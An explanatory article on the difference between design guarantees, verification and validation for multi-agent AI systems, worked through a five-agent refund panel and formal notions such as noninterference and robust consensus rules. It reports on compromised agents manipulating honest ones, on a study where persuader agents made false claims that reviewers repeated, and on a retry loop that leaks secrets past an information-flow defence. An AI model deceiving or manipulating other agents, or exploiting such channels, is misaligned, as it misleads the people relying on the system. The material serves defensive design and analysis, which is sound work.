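# Guaranteeing a multi-agent system's behaviour by design compared with verifying or validating it afterwards

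## What is claimed by a design guarantee, by verification and by validation

In computer science, an agent is a program that chooses its own actions to meet goals that a person has set. Today it usually has a language model at its core, which reads a request, picks the next step, calls other software and writes messages. A multi-agent system is a group of agents whose actions and messages affect one another. The textbook definitions of the 1990s, which *Requirements, Formal Verification and Model transformations of an Agent-based System* (2015) repeats, add that each agent has incomplete information or abilities, which is the usual reason for having more than one.

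Agents that exchange messages can change one another's decisions. *Scaling Trust* (2026), a programme thesis from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives the example of a delivery van whose agent pays residents' agents a small pollution fee before the van enters a street where people mind the fumes. A resident's agent that would otherwise turn the van away might let it in for a few pence. This is social influence, which means a change in one agent's beliefs, choices or actions that another agent causes by a message, an example, a reputation or pressure. The influence does some good here, but the van's agent could use the same channel to falsely claim that the van is electric, and a resident's agent that accepted the claim might waive the fee.

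Design guarantees, verification and validation support different claims about a multi-agent system, but they are easy to confuse because a supplier can sum up any of them as "the system is safe". A design guarantee is a theorem that every system built under certain rules has a particular property, as long as certain assumptions hold. Verification checks one system, or a model of it, against a specification, which is an exact statement of what the system must or must not do. Validation checks whether the specification and the assumptions fit the world in which the system will run.

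### One promise about five agents

An online shop might use a panel of five agents to decide refund requests. Each agent scores a request from 0 (refuse) to 1 (approve). The agents then share their scores and may revise them. The shop pays the refund if the median (middle) final score exceeds 0.5. The shop's owner wants to promise that one compromised agent cannot win approval for a refund that the other four would each refuse on their own. A compromised agent is one that departs from its rules because of an attack, an error or its own goals.

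| | A claim about the panel | What it ranges over | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design guarantee | If four final scores are 0.5 or lower, the fifth cannot bring about an approval | Every five-agent panel that decides by the median, including panels nobody has built | That the four scores stay at 0.5 or lower after the exchange |
| Verification | No sequence of revisions open to these agents leads from four refusals to an approval | This shop's program, or a model of it | That any model matches the running program, and that the specification is the right one |
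| Validation | Meeting the specification would protect the shop from the fraud it really faces | The panel's surroundings: customers, attackers, staff | That the cases someone examined resemble the cases to come |

The design guarantee in the table holds because the median of five scores is the third lowest, so if four of them are 0.5 or less, the median is too. Suppose the four agents, each working alone, give 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the compromised agent enters 1. The median is 0.3 and the shop refuses. Now suppose the agents see the scores, and the two least certain ones move from 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.55 and 0.6. The final scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.55, 0.6 and 1, so the median is 0.55 and the shop pays. The theorem is still true, but its assumption failed because the compromised agent changed the other scores before the median was taken.

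The shop owner's promise is stronger than the theorem because it starts from what the four agents would do alone. Even if true, the promise could be of little use if all five agents run the same language model. A trick that works on one may well work on the rest, and the promise covers only a single compromised agent.

### Winikoff's robot

In *Assurance of Agent Systems*, Winikoff (2010) asked how far formal verification can give people confidence in an agent system, and first defined terms that were already standard. Winikoff uses "assurance", admittedly an imprecise term, for any process that aims at confidence that a system will behave appropriately. Verification checks whether software meets its specification, while validation checks whether the specification meets the users' requirements. Formal verification is verification by mathematical reasoning, against either the whole specification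 or a few key properties, such as freedom from deadlock. Testing alone had already disappointed people, and Winikoff cites an agent system for a steel plant that did very well in every test, but whose developers would have had to try every steel recipe with every possible configuration of cooling boxes before release.

Winikoff's definition of validation mentions only the specification, but Winikoff's example of a small robot that clears rubbish from a grid gives a good reason to include the assumptions as well. The robot keeps a map that records each square's amount of rubbish or marks it "unknown". It inspects unknown squares, picks up any rubbish it finds, carries it to a bin and drops it. The specification is that the robot ends up holding nothing, with a map that shows no rubbish anywhere.

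To prove that the program reaches its goal, Winikoff defines a number that measures the remaining work. It is the amount of rubbish on the map plus half the amount the robot is holding. An unknown square counts as one unit more than the largest amount on any square. Picking up *t* units takes them off the map and adds them to the load, where they count half, so the number falls by *t*/2. Dropping the load or inspecting an unknown square also lowers it. A move leaves it unchanged, but the program never makes two moves in a row, so the number keeps falling until it reaches zero, which is the goal.

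Then Winikoff ran the program, and it failed. When the map showed a dirty square as clean, the robot stopped with rubbish still on the floor. This met the specification, which covered the map when it should have covered the floor. When the map showed rubbish on a clean square, the robot repeatedly tried to pick up rubbish that wasn't there. The proof relied on the unstated assumption that the map matched the floor, and also on the assumption that the grid contained a bin.

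An exhaustive run of 35,840,000 starting positions on a two-by-two grid found four kinds of error in just under 44 minutes, even with a bin present. A hundred random tests found two of them and a thousand found all four. A fairly small amount of testing therefore revealed errors that the proof had hidden, although only the proof covers grids of every size. Proofs can also be combined, an advantage that Winikoff stresses. If one proof shows that a first step always succeeds and provides whatever a second step needs, it can be joined with a proof of the second step to cover the whole job. Separate tests of the two steps cannot be combined in this way. *Conducting Verification and Validation of Multi-Agent Systems* (Al-Neaimi, Qatawneh and Al Saiyd, 2012) makes the corresponding point about agents, that successful tests of each one do not show that the system works.

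Winikoff also relies on a count of roughly 1,100 accidental deaths involving computers up to 1992. Software errors caused no more than 3 per cent of them, and faulty interaction between people and computers caused over 90 per cent. Those percentages can't be assumed to hold for agents that decide refunds, but the argument doesn't depend on them. A proof that a program meets its specification can only catch errors where the program departs from that specification.

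Getting the specification right is hard even when the goal looks simple. Winikoff (2012), in *Challenges and Directions for Engineering Multi-agent Systems*, gives the example of a requirement that packages "eventually" arrive, which is too weak if the customer needs them reasonably soon and too strong if a key bridge is out of use. Language models can now draft formal specifications from ordinary prose, but the drafts can misstate what was meant. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports a benchmark on which only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of such translations into a formal planning language kept the right meaning. A system could pass verification against a mistranslated specification and still do the wrong thing.

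Writers also use these terms differently. Al-Neaimi and colleagues use "validation" to mean the assurance that the final product meets the system requirements, which is close to what Winikoff means by "verification". A buyer who hears that a supplier has "validated" a system should ask what the supplier checked and what it was checked against.

### A design theorem and its assumptions

The median theorem is a very small example. A larger one comes from *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, in which Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) prove a result about systems where a manager agent sends one subtask to a group of agents and must choose one of their answers. Their rule, SecMAS, turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. It measures how alike two answers are by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way.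 With *m* agents, of which at most *f* are compromised, SecMAS adds up each answer's similarities to the *m* − *f* − 2 others most like it, and the manager takes the answer with the highest total. The idea is that sound answers resemble one another, and that a compromised minority cannot produce enough similar answers to pass for the majority.

The theorem needs an assumption about the uncompromised agents. There must be a number σ such that, for any ε between 0 and 1, each of their answers has a similarity above 1 − ε to the correct answer with probability greater than 1 − exp(−ε²/2σ²). Given that, the answer which SecMAS selects has a similarity to the correct one of more than 1 − *C*²ε, with probability greater than 1 − *m*·exp(−ε²/2σ²), where

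*C* = 1 + 2√((*m* − *f* − 2)/(*m* − 2*f* − 1)).

For five agents with one compromised, *C* is 3 and *C*² is 9, so with ε at 0.01 the selected answer has a similarity above 0.91. For that to hold with 95 per cent probability, each uncompromised agent must have about a 99 per cent chance of coming within 0.01 of a perfect match, which is a demanding condition. With three agents and one compromised, the fraction's denominator is zero, so the theorem gives no guarantee, even though two of the three agents are sound.

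The theorem is still impressive, because it holds even if the compromised agents collude and write anything they like, and it applies to any language models that satisfy its assumption. Whether real models satisfy it has to be measured. Wang and colleagues measured the similarities and found them concentrated around a fairly high value. That measurement is validation in support of a design guarantee. Checking that closeness between embeddings amounts to correctness would also be validation, and the link is far from obvious for two notes that differ only in the words "approve" and "refuse".

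The theorem also does not cover the refund panel because it assumes that the agents in a group answer independently, as they do in the systems that Wang and colleagues describe. The shop's agents see one another's scores, so a compromised agent can influence the answers that the theorem assumes to be good. The theorem applies only to single subtasks, not to how the manager divides the task or assembles the final pieces. Dantas and colleagues had found no system with formally grounded safety guarantees for whole tasks, and this theorem does not provide them.

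### Why the date of the check matters less than it seems

Engineering diagrams can give the impression that the claims differ mainly in timing, with guarantees coming before construction, verification after it and validation once the system has users. The V-model, which *VReAct* (2026) applies to agents built on language models, pairs each stage of design with a kind of test: unit tests for the detailed design, integration tests for the architecture and acceptance tests for the requirements.

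But an engineer can verify a model before anyone has written the program. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) describes one tool that produces a protocol specification with a proof of its security, and another that then implements the specification. Dantas and colleagues use "verification" for checks made before, during and after an agent acts. Conversely, a mathematician can check a design theorem years after the first panel went into service, by writing it out in a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof mechanically. The check still establishes a statement about every panel of that kind.

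Research on automatic construction further blurs the distinction between guarantees made before a system is built and those made afterwards. *As Soon as Possible but Rationally* (2024) considers two problems. Rational synthesis builds a system that meets its specification whenever the agents around it pursue their own goals. Rational verification checks an existing system under the same condition. Both assume that the other agents pursue their own goals, so neither result holds if an agent behaves in a way that none of its goals explains. A proof that the synthesis procedure is correct would be a design guarantee, because it would cover every system the procedure can build.

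A design guarantee need not require control of every agent, either. *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* considers a designer who controls only some of the agents and must use them to make the whole system behave as intended. The shop's designer is in that position as soon as one of its five agents is compromised.

These kinds of claim can be combined. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2011) discusses social laws, which are restrictions that a designer builds into agents to keep them safe, and notes that the designer may not foresee every law the agents will need once they start to learn. The paper suggests using such laws and also verifying the agents again after they learn.

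### "By design" as a theorem and as an intention

Wang and colleagues use "by design" in their title and support it with a theorem, but the phrase often appears without one. In its programme thesis, ARIA looks forward to personal agents that deal with one another directly, with "privacy guaranteed by architecture, not a platform's promise". This is a reasonable aim, but it does not yet specify which architectures, what counts as a breach of privacy, or what an attacker may do, so there is nothing yet to prove. The agency acknowledges this in its call for proposals, where it compares the security of AI today with information security before modern cryptography, when researchers lacked the basic definitions and could only watch systems fail.

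Some uses fall in between. Winikoff recommends building agents' interactions from something higher-level than single messages, much as programmers use a garbage collector to avoid a whole class of memory errors. For instance, agents that track their commitments to one another can agree on who owes what even when messages reach them in different orders. Winikoff writes that with such designs certain errors "simply cannot occur", but adds that the result about commitments holds under certain conditions. A buyer should ask the supplier for those conditions, because other people can check a claim that states the systems it covers, the property and the assumptions.

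### The money behind the question in 2026

ARIA, a public body, has £49.8 million for its Scaling Trust programme, which funds tools that let agents deal securely with strangers. In its February 2026 call, ARIA asked, among other things, for fundamental research that turns "empirical security into provable guarantees". It planned to fund three research centres, at roughly £2–3 million each, and four to twelve smaller teams. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists only two initial theory teams. Part of their work concerns "self-proving" models, which learn to produce a checkable proof along with each answer. The programme also includes the Arena, a public contest in which agents will face live attacks. ARIA first planned to launch it in the third quarter of 2026, but its *Scaling Trust* page now gives early 2027.

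In June 2026 ARIA joined Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and the Cooperative AI Foundation, with support from Google.org, in a funding call for multi-agent safety research worth up to $10 million. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) gives as the reason that most safety evaluations examine models in isolation, while groups of agents can suddenly develop new behaviour. Grants are up to $1 million each, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, and the funders expected to choose the recipients in autumn 2026.

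Schmidt Sciences' agenda, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, differs in emphasis from ARIA's theory track. It invites theory but treats the shortage of realistic test environments as the first bottleneck. One of its research questions is how far single agents' susceptibility to manipulation shapes the whole group's behaviour. It also calls for test environments whose builders can state the conditions under which people should, and should not, trust conclusions drawn from them.

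## Stating the property and the assumptions

The owner of the online shop might start with the wish that the agents on the refund panel should not mislead each other. Nobody can prove or test that as it stands, because it leaves open what counts as misleading and how to recognise it in the panel's behaviour. To turn it into a specification, the owner has to rewrite it as a statement about runs. A run is the full sequence of states a system passes through. For the panel, a run starts when a request arrives and includes the first scores, the messages, the final scores and the decision.

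Such statements come in several kinds, which differ in the evidence that can count against them.

| Kind of property | An instance on the refund panel | What can refute it | What it takes to establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: something bad never happens | The shop never pays unless at least three final scores exceed 0.5 | One run, up to the bad payment | An argument that covers every step the panel can take |
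| Liveness: something good eventually happens | Every request eventually gets a decision | No finite run, because the decision may still come | A proof that the panel cannot stall for ever |
| Hyperproperty: several runs stand in a certain relation | Agent B's final score is the same whatever agent A says | Two runs that differ only in A's message, if the agents are not random | A proof about every pair of runs |
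| Probabilistic bound | The shop wrongly pays at most one request in 1,000 | Nothing outright, though many runs can make it very hard to believe | A calculation from known probabilities |
| Strategic ability | No two agents can together force an approval | A joint plan for two agents that wins against every reply | A reply that defeats each joint plan |
| Any number of agents | In a panel of any odd size, no minority can push the median above 0.5 if the rest stay at or below it | One panel size at which it fails | An argument that does not depend on the size |

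### Safety, liveness and the split between them

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) define a property of single runs as the set of runs it allows. It is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into an allowed run. For example, once the shop has paid on only two scores above 0.5, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning can still continue into an allowed run. Requiring that every request eventually gets a decision is a liveness property, because a request that has waited a year might still get its decision tomorrow.

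Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "Every request gets a decision within an hour" is a safety property because a log of that hour is enough to detect a violation. Dantas and colleagues get a similar effect by treating an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions, so that "eventually" has to mean "before the plan ends". For a shop, the version with a deadline is nearly always the better promise.

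Many requirements, such as "the agents exchange nothing but scores until the panel decides, and the panel does decide", combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of single runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. They used topology, but the proof can be given without it. Take any property P, and let S contain every run whose finite beginnings can all continue into runs in P. Any run outside S has a finite beginning that cannot continue into P, and every continuation of that beginning is also outside S, so S is a safety property. Let L contain the runs in P together with all the runs outside S. If a finite beginning can continue into P, it can continue into L. If it cannot, all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L. L is therefore a liveness property. Every run in P is in both S and L, and any run in both must be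 in P, so P is their intersection.

The split is useful because each part needs a different kind of proof. For the safety part, an engineer looks for a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. For the liveness part, the engineer looks for a quantity that cannot keep falling for ever, like the remaining work of Winikoff's robot. But Alpern and Schneider also showed that, in any system with at least two states, every property is the intersection of two liveness properties. A supplier could therefore, in principle, restate a plain safety promise as two liveness promises, and no log could show that either promise, taken alone, had been broken.

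### Influence as a comparison between runs

Suppose agent A sends the score 1, and agent B's score then rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The log shows that B changed its score after hearing from A, but not that A was the cause. Three other agents also sent scores, and B might have gone up anyway on a second reading of the request. To find out, someone has to hold everything else fixed, change what A says and see whether B's score changes. As a specification, this becomes a statement about pairs of runs:

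for all runs *r* and *r*′: if rest(*r*) = rest(*r*′), then score_B(*r*) = score_B(*r*′).

Here "rest" stands for everything that reaches B from outside except A's messages, including the request. The property is noninterference, which requires that changing one input leaves a protected output unchanged. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys the formal languages for such statements. A basic one, HyperLTL, adds "for all runs" and "there is a run" to an ordinary logic of time.

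*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) explains why no property of single runs can express noninterference. A property of single runs is a set of allowed runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of allowed systems, each of which is a set of runs. Any run agrees with itself, so any system with only one run satisfies noninterference. If noninterference were a test on single runs, every run would therefore pass it, and so would every system, including a panel on which B copies A.

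Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Local Allow, Global Deny* that, for AI agents, a checker that looks at one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will catch no violations. Their example is a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In two runs the user is free at the same hours, but the assistant offers different ones because a busy slot in one run is a confidential interview. Neither offer looks wrong by itself, so the violation shows only when the two runs are compared.

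If the agents are not random, two finite runs are enough to refute noninterference. Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty "*k*-safety" if *k* finite runs are always enough to show a violation. In one of their examples, a system holds a secret in *k* pieces and must never give out every piece across all its runs. The panel would break such a rule if a fraudster could get a sixteen-digit card number out of it in four conversations, four digits at a time, and all four logs would be needed to show the violation.

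The phrase "everything else fixed" has two readings, depending on whether other agents may respond when one agent's message changes. Suppose the panel has two rounds. A's high score persuades agent C in the first, and B, who ignores A, follows C in the second. A comparison that holds C's messages fixed measures only direct influence, and A has none on B. Letting C respond measures total influence, and A then has a good deal. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining the behaviour of groups of agents, takes the second approach by overriding one agent's actions and simulating how the others would respond. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that a changed action alters the history behind every later decision. A method described in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) fixes the history only up to the decision under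 study, tries other messages from one agent and compares what follows. Total influence is what matters to the shop's owner, who loses the same money whether A influences B directly or through C.

Experimenters can also break the rule in less obvious ways. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared runs in which they told one agent to sway another with baseline runs without that instruction. The baseline runs ended at the second agent's first decision, but the other runs continued after it refused. The researchers note that their measured effects therefore partly reflect the second agent's extra chances to say yes.

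Strict noninterference is usually too strong. If the five panel members cannot affect one another, they are casting separate votes and have no reason to exchange scores. The owner can relax the property by naming the facts that may affect B, or by limiting the size of the effect. Suppose the exchange could move a sound agent's score by at most 0.1 from the score it would give alone. The two agents that started at 0.3 and 0.4 and ended at 0.55 and 0.6 could then have reached at most 0.4 and 0.5, and the shop would have refused.

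The owner's original promise about one compromised agent is also a comparison, because it refers to what the other four would do alone. The owner can avoid the comparison by using the panel's first scores. "If four of the first scores are 0.5 or lower, the shop does not pay" is a safety property, and a single log is enough to refute it. However, this rule also prevents payment when only one honest agent spots the receipt at first and then convinces the others. Using it in place of the original promise assumes that each agent's first score matches what it would have decided alone.

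### Random agents

*Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) applies noninterference to a journal's reviewing process, where it would require an editor to make the same decision whenever the information is the same. Few editors would meet this requirement, and neither would most agents built on language models, which usually pick their words partly at random and can score the same request differently on different days. Two runs in which B gives different scores therefore refute nothing, because chance may explain the difference.

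One repair, generalised noninterference, constrains only which outcomes are possible. Any outcome that can follow one message from A must also be able to follow any other message from A. This condition is much too weak for persuasion. If B approves 1 per cent of the time when A is honest and 99 per cent of the time when A lies, B still satisfies it, because both outcomes are possible in both cases.

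So the comparison has to be between probabilities. For every pair of messages *x* and *y* that A might send,

P(B approves | A says *x*, rest) = P(B approves | A says *y*, rest).

Clarkson and Schneider express probabilistic noninterference in this form, as an equality between the probabilities of what an observer sees. No one can tell from a single log whether it holds. Pandey and colleagues prove that any single record a checker might see could have come from an agent that ignores the protected information or from one that depends on it. On the panel, the record "A urged approval and B approved" could come from a B that decides by tossing a coin, or from a B that approves nine times in ten when A urges it to and never otherwise.

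B can also fail to answer. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) prove a form of probabilistic noninterference for programs that call language models, but their guarantee still allows protected information to affect whether the program finishes. They measure the difference this makes as half the sum, over all answers, of the change in each answer's probability, and show that it cannot exceed the average chance of not finishing. If B fails to answer 2 per cent of the time after one message and 4 per cent after another, the difference is at most 0.03. That is small, but a specification for the panel should still count "no answer" as one of B's possible outcomes, because otherwise A could block refunds by making B stall.

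A probabilistic bound on wrongful payments is also a statement about the whole collection of runs. Clarkson and Schneider give the similar example of a limit on mean response time over all runs, which may allow a slow response if the others are quick enough. A finite set of runs cannot strictly refute such a limit, since further good runs could bring the average back down. If requests were independent and wrongful payments occurred at a limit of one in 1,000, the probability of three in the first ten requests would be about one in eight million. The owner would be right to stop believing the limit held, but the runs would not contradict it. Conversely, 300 test requests without a wrongful payment would rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 1 per cent, which is ten times the limit.

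The bound also needs to specify which requests it covers. A panel can average one error in 1,000 requests and still approve every fraudulent request above £1,000, if those make up one request in 1,000. An attacker who discovers this will send more such requests. A bound that holds separately for each type of request is harder to establish but much more useful.

### What a group can force, and panels of any size

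Two agents can force an approval if they have a joint plan that leads to one whatever the other three do. On a median panel they have no such plan, because the other three can all enter 0. But a guarantee that no two agents can force an approval still allows two agents to persuade a third to agree to every request, which doesn't count as forcing because the third could have refused. An owner who worries about this case can fix the other three agents' programs in the specification and ask whether any two agents can get an approval against those programs. Finkbeiner's survey mentions HyperATL*, a logic for such questions that extends HyperLTL to games between coalitions.

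An agent's ability to force an outcome is also different from its ability to know something. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) describes two versions of a hiring system. The applicant can't guarantee an offer in either version, but in one of them the applicant learns afterwards what the recruiter wanted, and so why the application failed. If the shop's panel tells every agent how the others voted, a compromised agent can force no more than before, but it learns which agents to try to influence next time.

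A claim about panels of any size needs an argument that does not depend on the size. In a panel of 2*f* + 1 agents, the median is the (*f* + 1)th lowest score, so if *f* + 1 scores are 0.5 or lower, the median is too. This holds for every *f*, whereas checking panels of three, five and seven would not show that it holds for nine. It also matters whether the claim allows for a fixed number of compromised agents or a fixed share, because tolerating one compromised agent is a much weaker guarantee in a panel of 101 than in a panel of five.

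### Assumptions that need writing down

Any of these statements can be true under one set of assumptions and false under another. For the refund panel, a supplier should state at least the following:

- How many agents may be compromised, and why no more than that. Running the five agents on different language models would be one reason.
- Whether compromised agents collude. Two that act separately may enter 0 and 1 and cancel out, while two that collude will both enter 1. A theorem that allows for collusion also covers agents that act separately, but not the other way round.
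- Which channels exist. Agents may affect one another through free text, shared files or the time they take to reply, as well as through scores. Garby and colleagues describe a defence called CaMeL that tracks secrets carefully inside its interpreter but runs inside an ordinary retry loop, which it does not track. Each blocked attempt can reveal one bit, and an attacker can repeat the loop until the whole secret is out.
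- What memory carries over between requests. Agent A might earn trust with fifty honest scores and spend it on the fifty-first. Two runs are then comparable only if they start from the same memories, unless the specification treats the whole series of requests as one run.
- Whether the underlying models stay fixed. A theorem that allows any program in B's place survives an update to B, but a measured probability does not.

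Even a change that only removes behaviour can break a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so its possible outputs do not depend on the secret. A version that always outputs the secret does only what the first version could have done, but it reveals the secret. Reducing the randomness of B's model could damage the panel in a similar way if B's remaining outputs tend to side with A. Removing runs cannot break a hyperproperty that a finite set of runs can refute, because it cannot create a conflict between the runs that are left.

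### Fair persuasion and manipulation

The statements so far restrict all influence between agents, whether or not it misleads, but the owner may well want agents to correct one another's mistakes. Smith and colleagues separate three ways for one agent to change another's behaviour. An agent can persuade by offering information, arguments or framings that the other takes into its reasoning, deceive by supplying false premises, or coerce by making threats and imposing penalties. To make deception measurable, they count a claim as false if the documents in the test scenario contradict it.

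Smith and colleagues told the agents in their persuasion runs not to make anything up. By that definition, 57 per cent of those runs still contained a false claim in the three scenarios where one agent had to approve another's proposal, compared with 3.5 per cent of the baseline runs. But the definition misses some unsupported claims. In code reviews, some agents asserted facts about the software's deployment that they had no way of knowing, and the reviewing agents repeated them as fact. These claims did not count as false because the documents neither confirmed nor contradicted them. Testing instead whether an agent believed its own claim would be hard, because the rate at which models later admitted their false claims ranged from 18 to 100 per cent. Smith and colleagues also list "manipulation" among the techniques of persuasion, so one of their categories includes both fair and unfair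 influence.

Someone who thinks that manipulation can be formalised would start by listing what may properly affect B, such as the order record, the receipt and the delivery log. The specification then requires that any two messages from A with the same checkable content give the same probabilities for B's score. Flattery, false urgency and claims of authority count as manipulation to the extent that they change the score, which a tester can measure by rewording messages. Finkbeiner and Siber treat explainability, another contested notion, similarly. They write several formal definitions of it and show how these distinguish explainable systems from unexplainable ones, while accepting that no definition is universally correct.

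A sceptic would reply that someone must still make the hard judgement when writing the list. Pandey and colleagues concede that deciding what may influence an output can take substantial human judgement. The rule also permits some misleading arguments and forbids some fair ones. A can mislead B with true facts, by citing three parcels that a courier lost and omitting the four thousand that arrived. A can also persuade B fairly without new evidence, by pointing out that B has misread the returns policy, but the rule would forbid this. An exception for good reasoning would need a definition of good reasoning. Alpern and Schneider thought it "naive to hope for a proof" that even a definition of liveness is correct, because "good things" are not a well-defined concept, and manipulation is far less well defined.

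The sceptic is probably right that no formula captures "manipulation". The owner can still promise something narrower that testers can check, for example that rewording A's message, with the evidence unchanged, shifts B's approval rate by no more than two percentage points. It would be wrong to describe this as "no manipulation", and the supplier should state alongside the promise that it does not cover selective use of true facts. How much that exception matters depends on what the shop's fraudsters do, which has to be established through validation.

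## Limiting influence through the rule for combining opinions

The shop's owner can limit one agent's influence on the others by fixing the formula that turns the scores an agent receives into its next score. A theorem about the formula applies to every panel that uses it. The oldest formulas average the scores, and some also pull each agent back towards its first opinion. A later formula discards extreme scores before averaging and protects the panel quite differently.

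### Averaging over and over

In the DeGroot model, each agent replaces its score with a weighted average of all the scores, and does so again in every round:

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ(*t*).

Here *x*ᵢ(*t*) is agent *i*'s score after *t* rounds, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight that agent *i* gives to agent *j*. No weight is negative, and each agent's weights add up to 1. According to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017), DeGroot wanted a simple way for experts to merge their probability estimates. To measure social power, the social psychologist French had earlier studied the case in which an agent gives equal weight to itself and everyone it hears. In the tutorial's example, three agents sit in a row and each hears only itself and its neighbours. They end up agreeing on a weighted average of their first scores, with a weight of 3/7 for the middle agent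 and 2/7 for each of the other two.

When every agent is honest, averaging makes the result more accurate. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) treats each agent's first score as the truth plus independent noise with variance *s*². The variance of the group's estimate is then *s*² times the sum of the squared weights on the first scores. Weighting five agents equally reduces it to *s*²/5, while putting all the weight on one agent leaves it at *s*².

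A compromised agent can gain all the weight by never changing its score. Suppose every honest agent on the refund panel moves to the plain average of all five scores in each round, and the compromised agent stays at 1. If the honest agents start at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, they all reach 0.4 after one round and 0.52 after two, and the shop pays. Each further round closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 1. Even if all four honest agents start at 0, they pass 0.5 in the fourth round.

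The DeGroot model keeps every score between the lowest and highest initial scores, as the tutorial shows. But that range includes the compromised agent's score, so on this panel it extends to 1.

### Anchoring each agent to its first score

The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds an anchor. Each agent keeps giving some weight, λᵢ, to the score it started with:

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = λᵢ *x*ᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ(*t*).

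Xing, Raghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations*, write this for all agents at once as *x*(*t* + 1) = (*I* − Λ)*Wx*(*t*) + Λ*x*(0), where *W* holds the weights, Λ has the anchors on its diagonal and *I* is the identity matrix. Once the scores stop moving, *x*(*t* + 1) equals *x*(*t*), and solving for it gives

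*x*(∞) = *V x*(0), with *V* = (*I* − (*I* − Λ)*W*)⁻¹ Λ.

The inverse exists if every agent either has an anchor or hears, directly or through others, an agent that has one. *V* is a matrix of total influence. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the change in agent *i*'s final score per unit of change in agent *j*'s first score, with all the other agents free to respond. The inverse equals the sum *I* + (*I* − Λ)*W* + ((*I* − Λ)*W*)² + …, whose terms after *I* give the influence passed in one step, in two steps through an intermediary, and so on.

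Suppose each honest agent on the refund panel takes half its own first score and half the current average of all five. If the four honest agents start at *h* and the compromised one stays at 1, their resting score *x* satisfies

*x* = *h*/2 + (4*x* + 1)/10, so *x* = 1/6 + 5*h*/6.

The honest scores rise by (1 − *h*)/6, which is at most 1/6. The compromised agent would not gain by changing its score along the way, because all the weights are positive and a lower score could only pull the others down. In the row of *V* for an honest agent, its own first score counts for 7/12, each honest colleague's for 1/12 and the compromised agent's for 1/6. The compromised agent has twice an honest colleague's influence because it never changes its score. Its direct influence in one round is 1/10, and the rest comes through the other agents.

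With first scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the honest agents settle at 0.3, 0.35, 0.4 and 0.45. The median is 0.4, so the shop refuses the refund. But if all four start at 0.45, they settle at about 0.54, and the shop pays a refund that each of them would have refused. The same happens whenever all four start at the same score above 0.4 and up to 0.5. The limit on influence still holds in these cases, but it is weaker than the owner's promise.

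A stronger anchor shrinks the range of panels that the compromised agent can flip. If every honest agent has anchor λ, the compromised agent's total influence is (1 − λ)/(1 + 4λ), and it can flip a panel whose honest agents start above 0.6 − 0.1/λ. At λ = 0.8, its influence is about 0.05, and it can still flip panels that start between 0.475 and 0.5. Only λ = 1 prevents this, and the agents then ignore each other completely.

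The owner could instead raise the approval threshold. With anchors of one half, four honest agents that start at or below 0.5 can't finish above 7/12, or about 0.583. If the shop pays only when the median exceeds 7/12, the promise holds against one compromised agent. The drawback is that five honest agents that all score a request at 0.55 would now refuse it.

Papers differ in which term λ multiplies, so anyone reusing a published value should check the formula it came from. Xing and colleagues apply λ to an agent's first opinion, while *Social Networks of LLM Agents* applies it to the other agents' opinions. On the refund panel, an anchor of 0.9 on the first opinion limits the compromised agent's influence to about 2 per cent. Applying 0.9 to the other agents' opinions by mistake would raise it to 64 per cent.

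### Discarding extreme scores

In *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) designed a rule called W-MSR ("weighted mean subsequence reduced") for networks in which some members may behave as badly as possible and nobody knows which. As *Maintaining Strong r-Robustness in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Networks using Control Barrier Functions* (2024) states it, each agent discards the *F* highest scores strictly above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than *F*. It does the same with the lowest scores below its own, then averages the remaining scores with its own.

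If at most *F* agents are compromised, no honest agent's score can leave the range of the honest agents' initial scores. Let *M* be the highest honest score at some moment. Any score above *M* must come from a compromised agent, so there are at most *F* such scores. They are also the highest on the panel, so every honest agent discards them. Each honest agent then averages scores no greater than *M*, so its new score is also at most *M*. The same argument works for the lowest honest score and in every later round.

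For the refund panel with *F* = 1, this result guarantees the owner's promise. If four honest agents start with scores at or below 0.5, their scores stay in that range, so the median is also at or below 0.5 and the shop refuses. The theorem about the median assumed that these four scores would stay at or below 0.5 after the exchange, and the trimming rule now guarantees this. The remaining assumption is that each agent's first score is the one it would have given alone.

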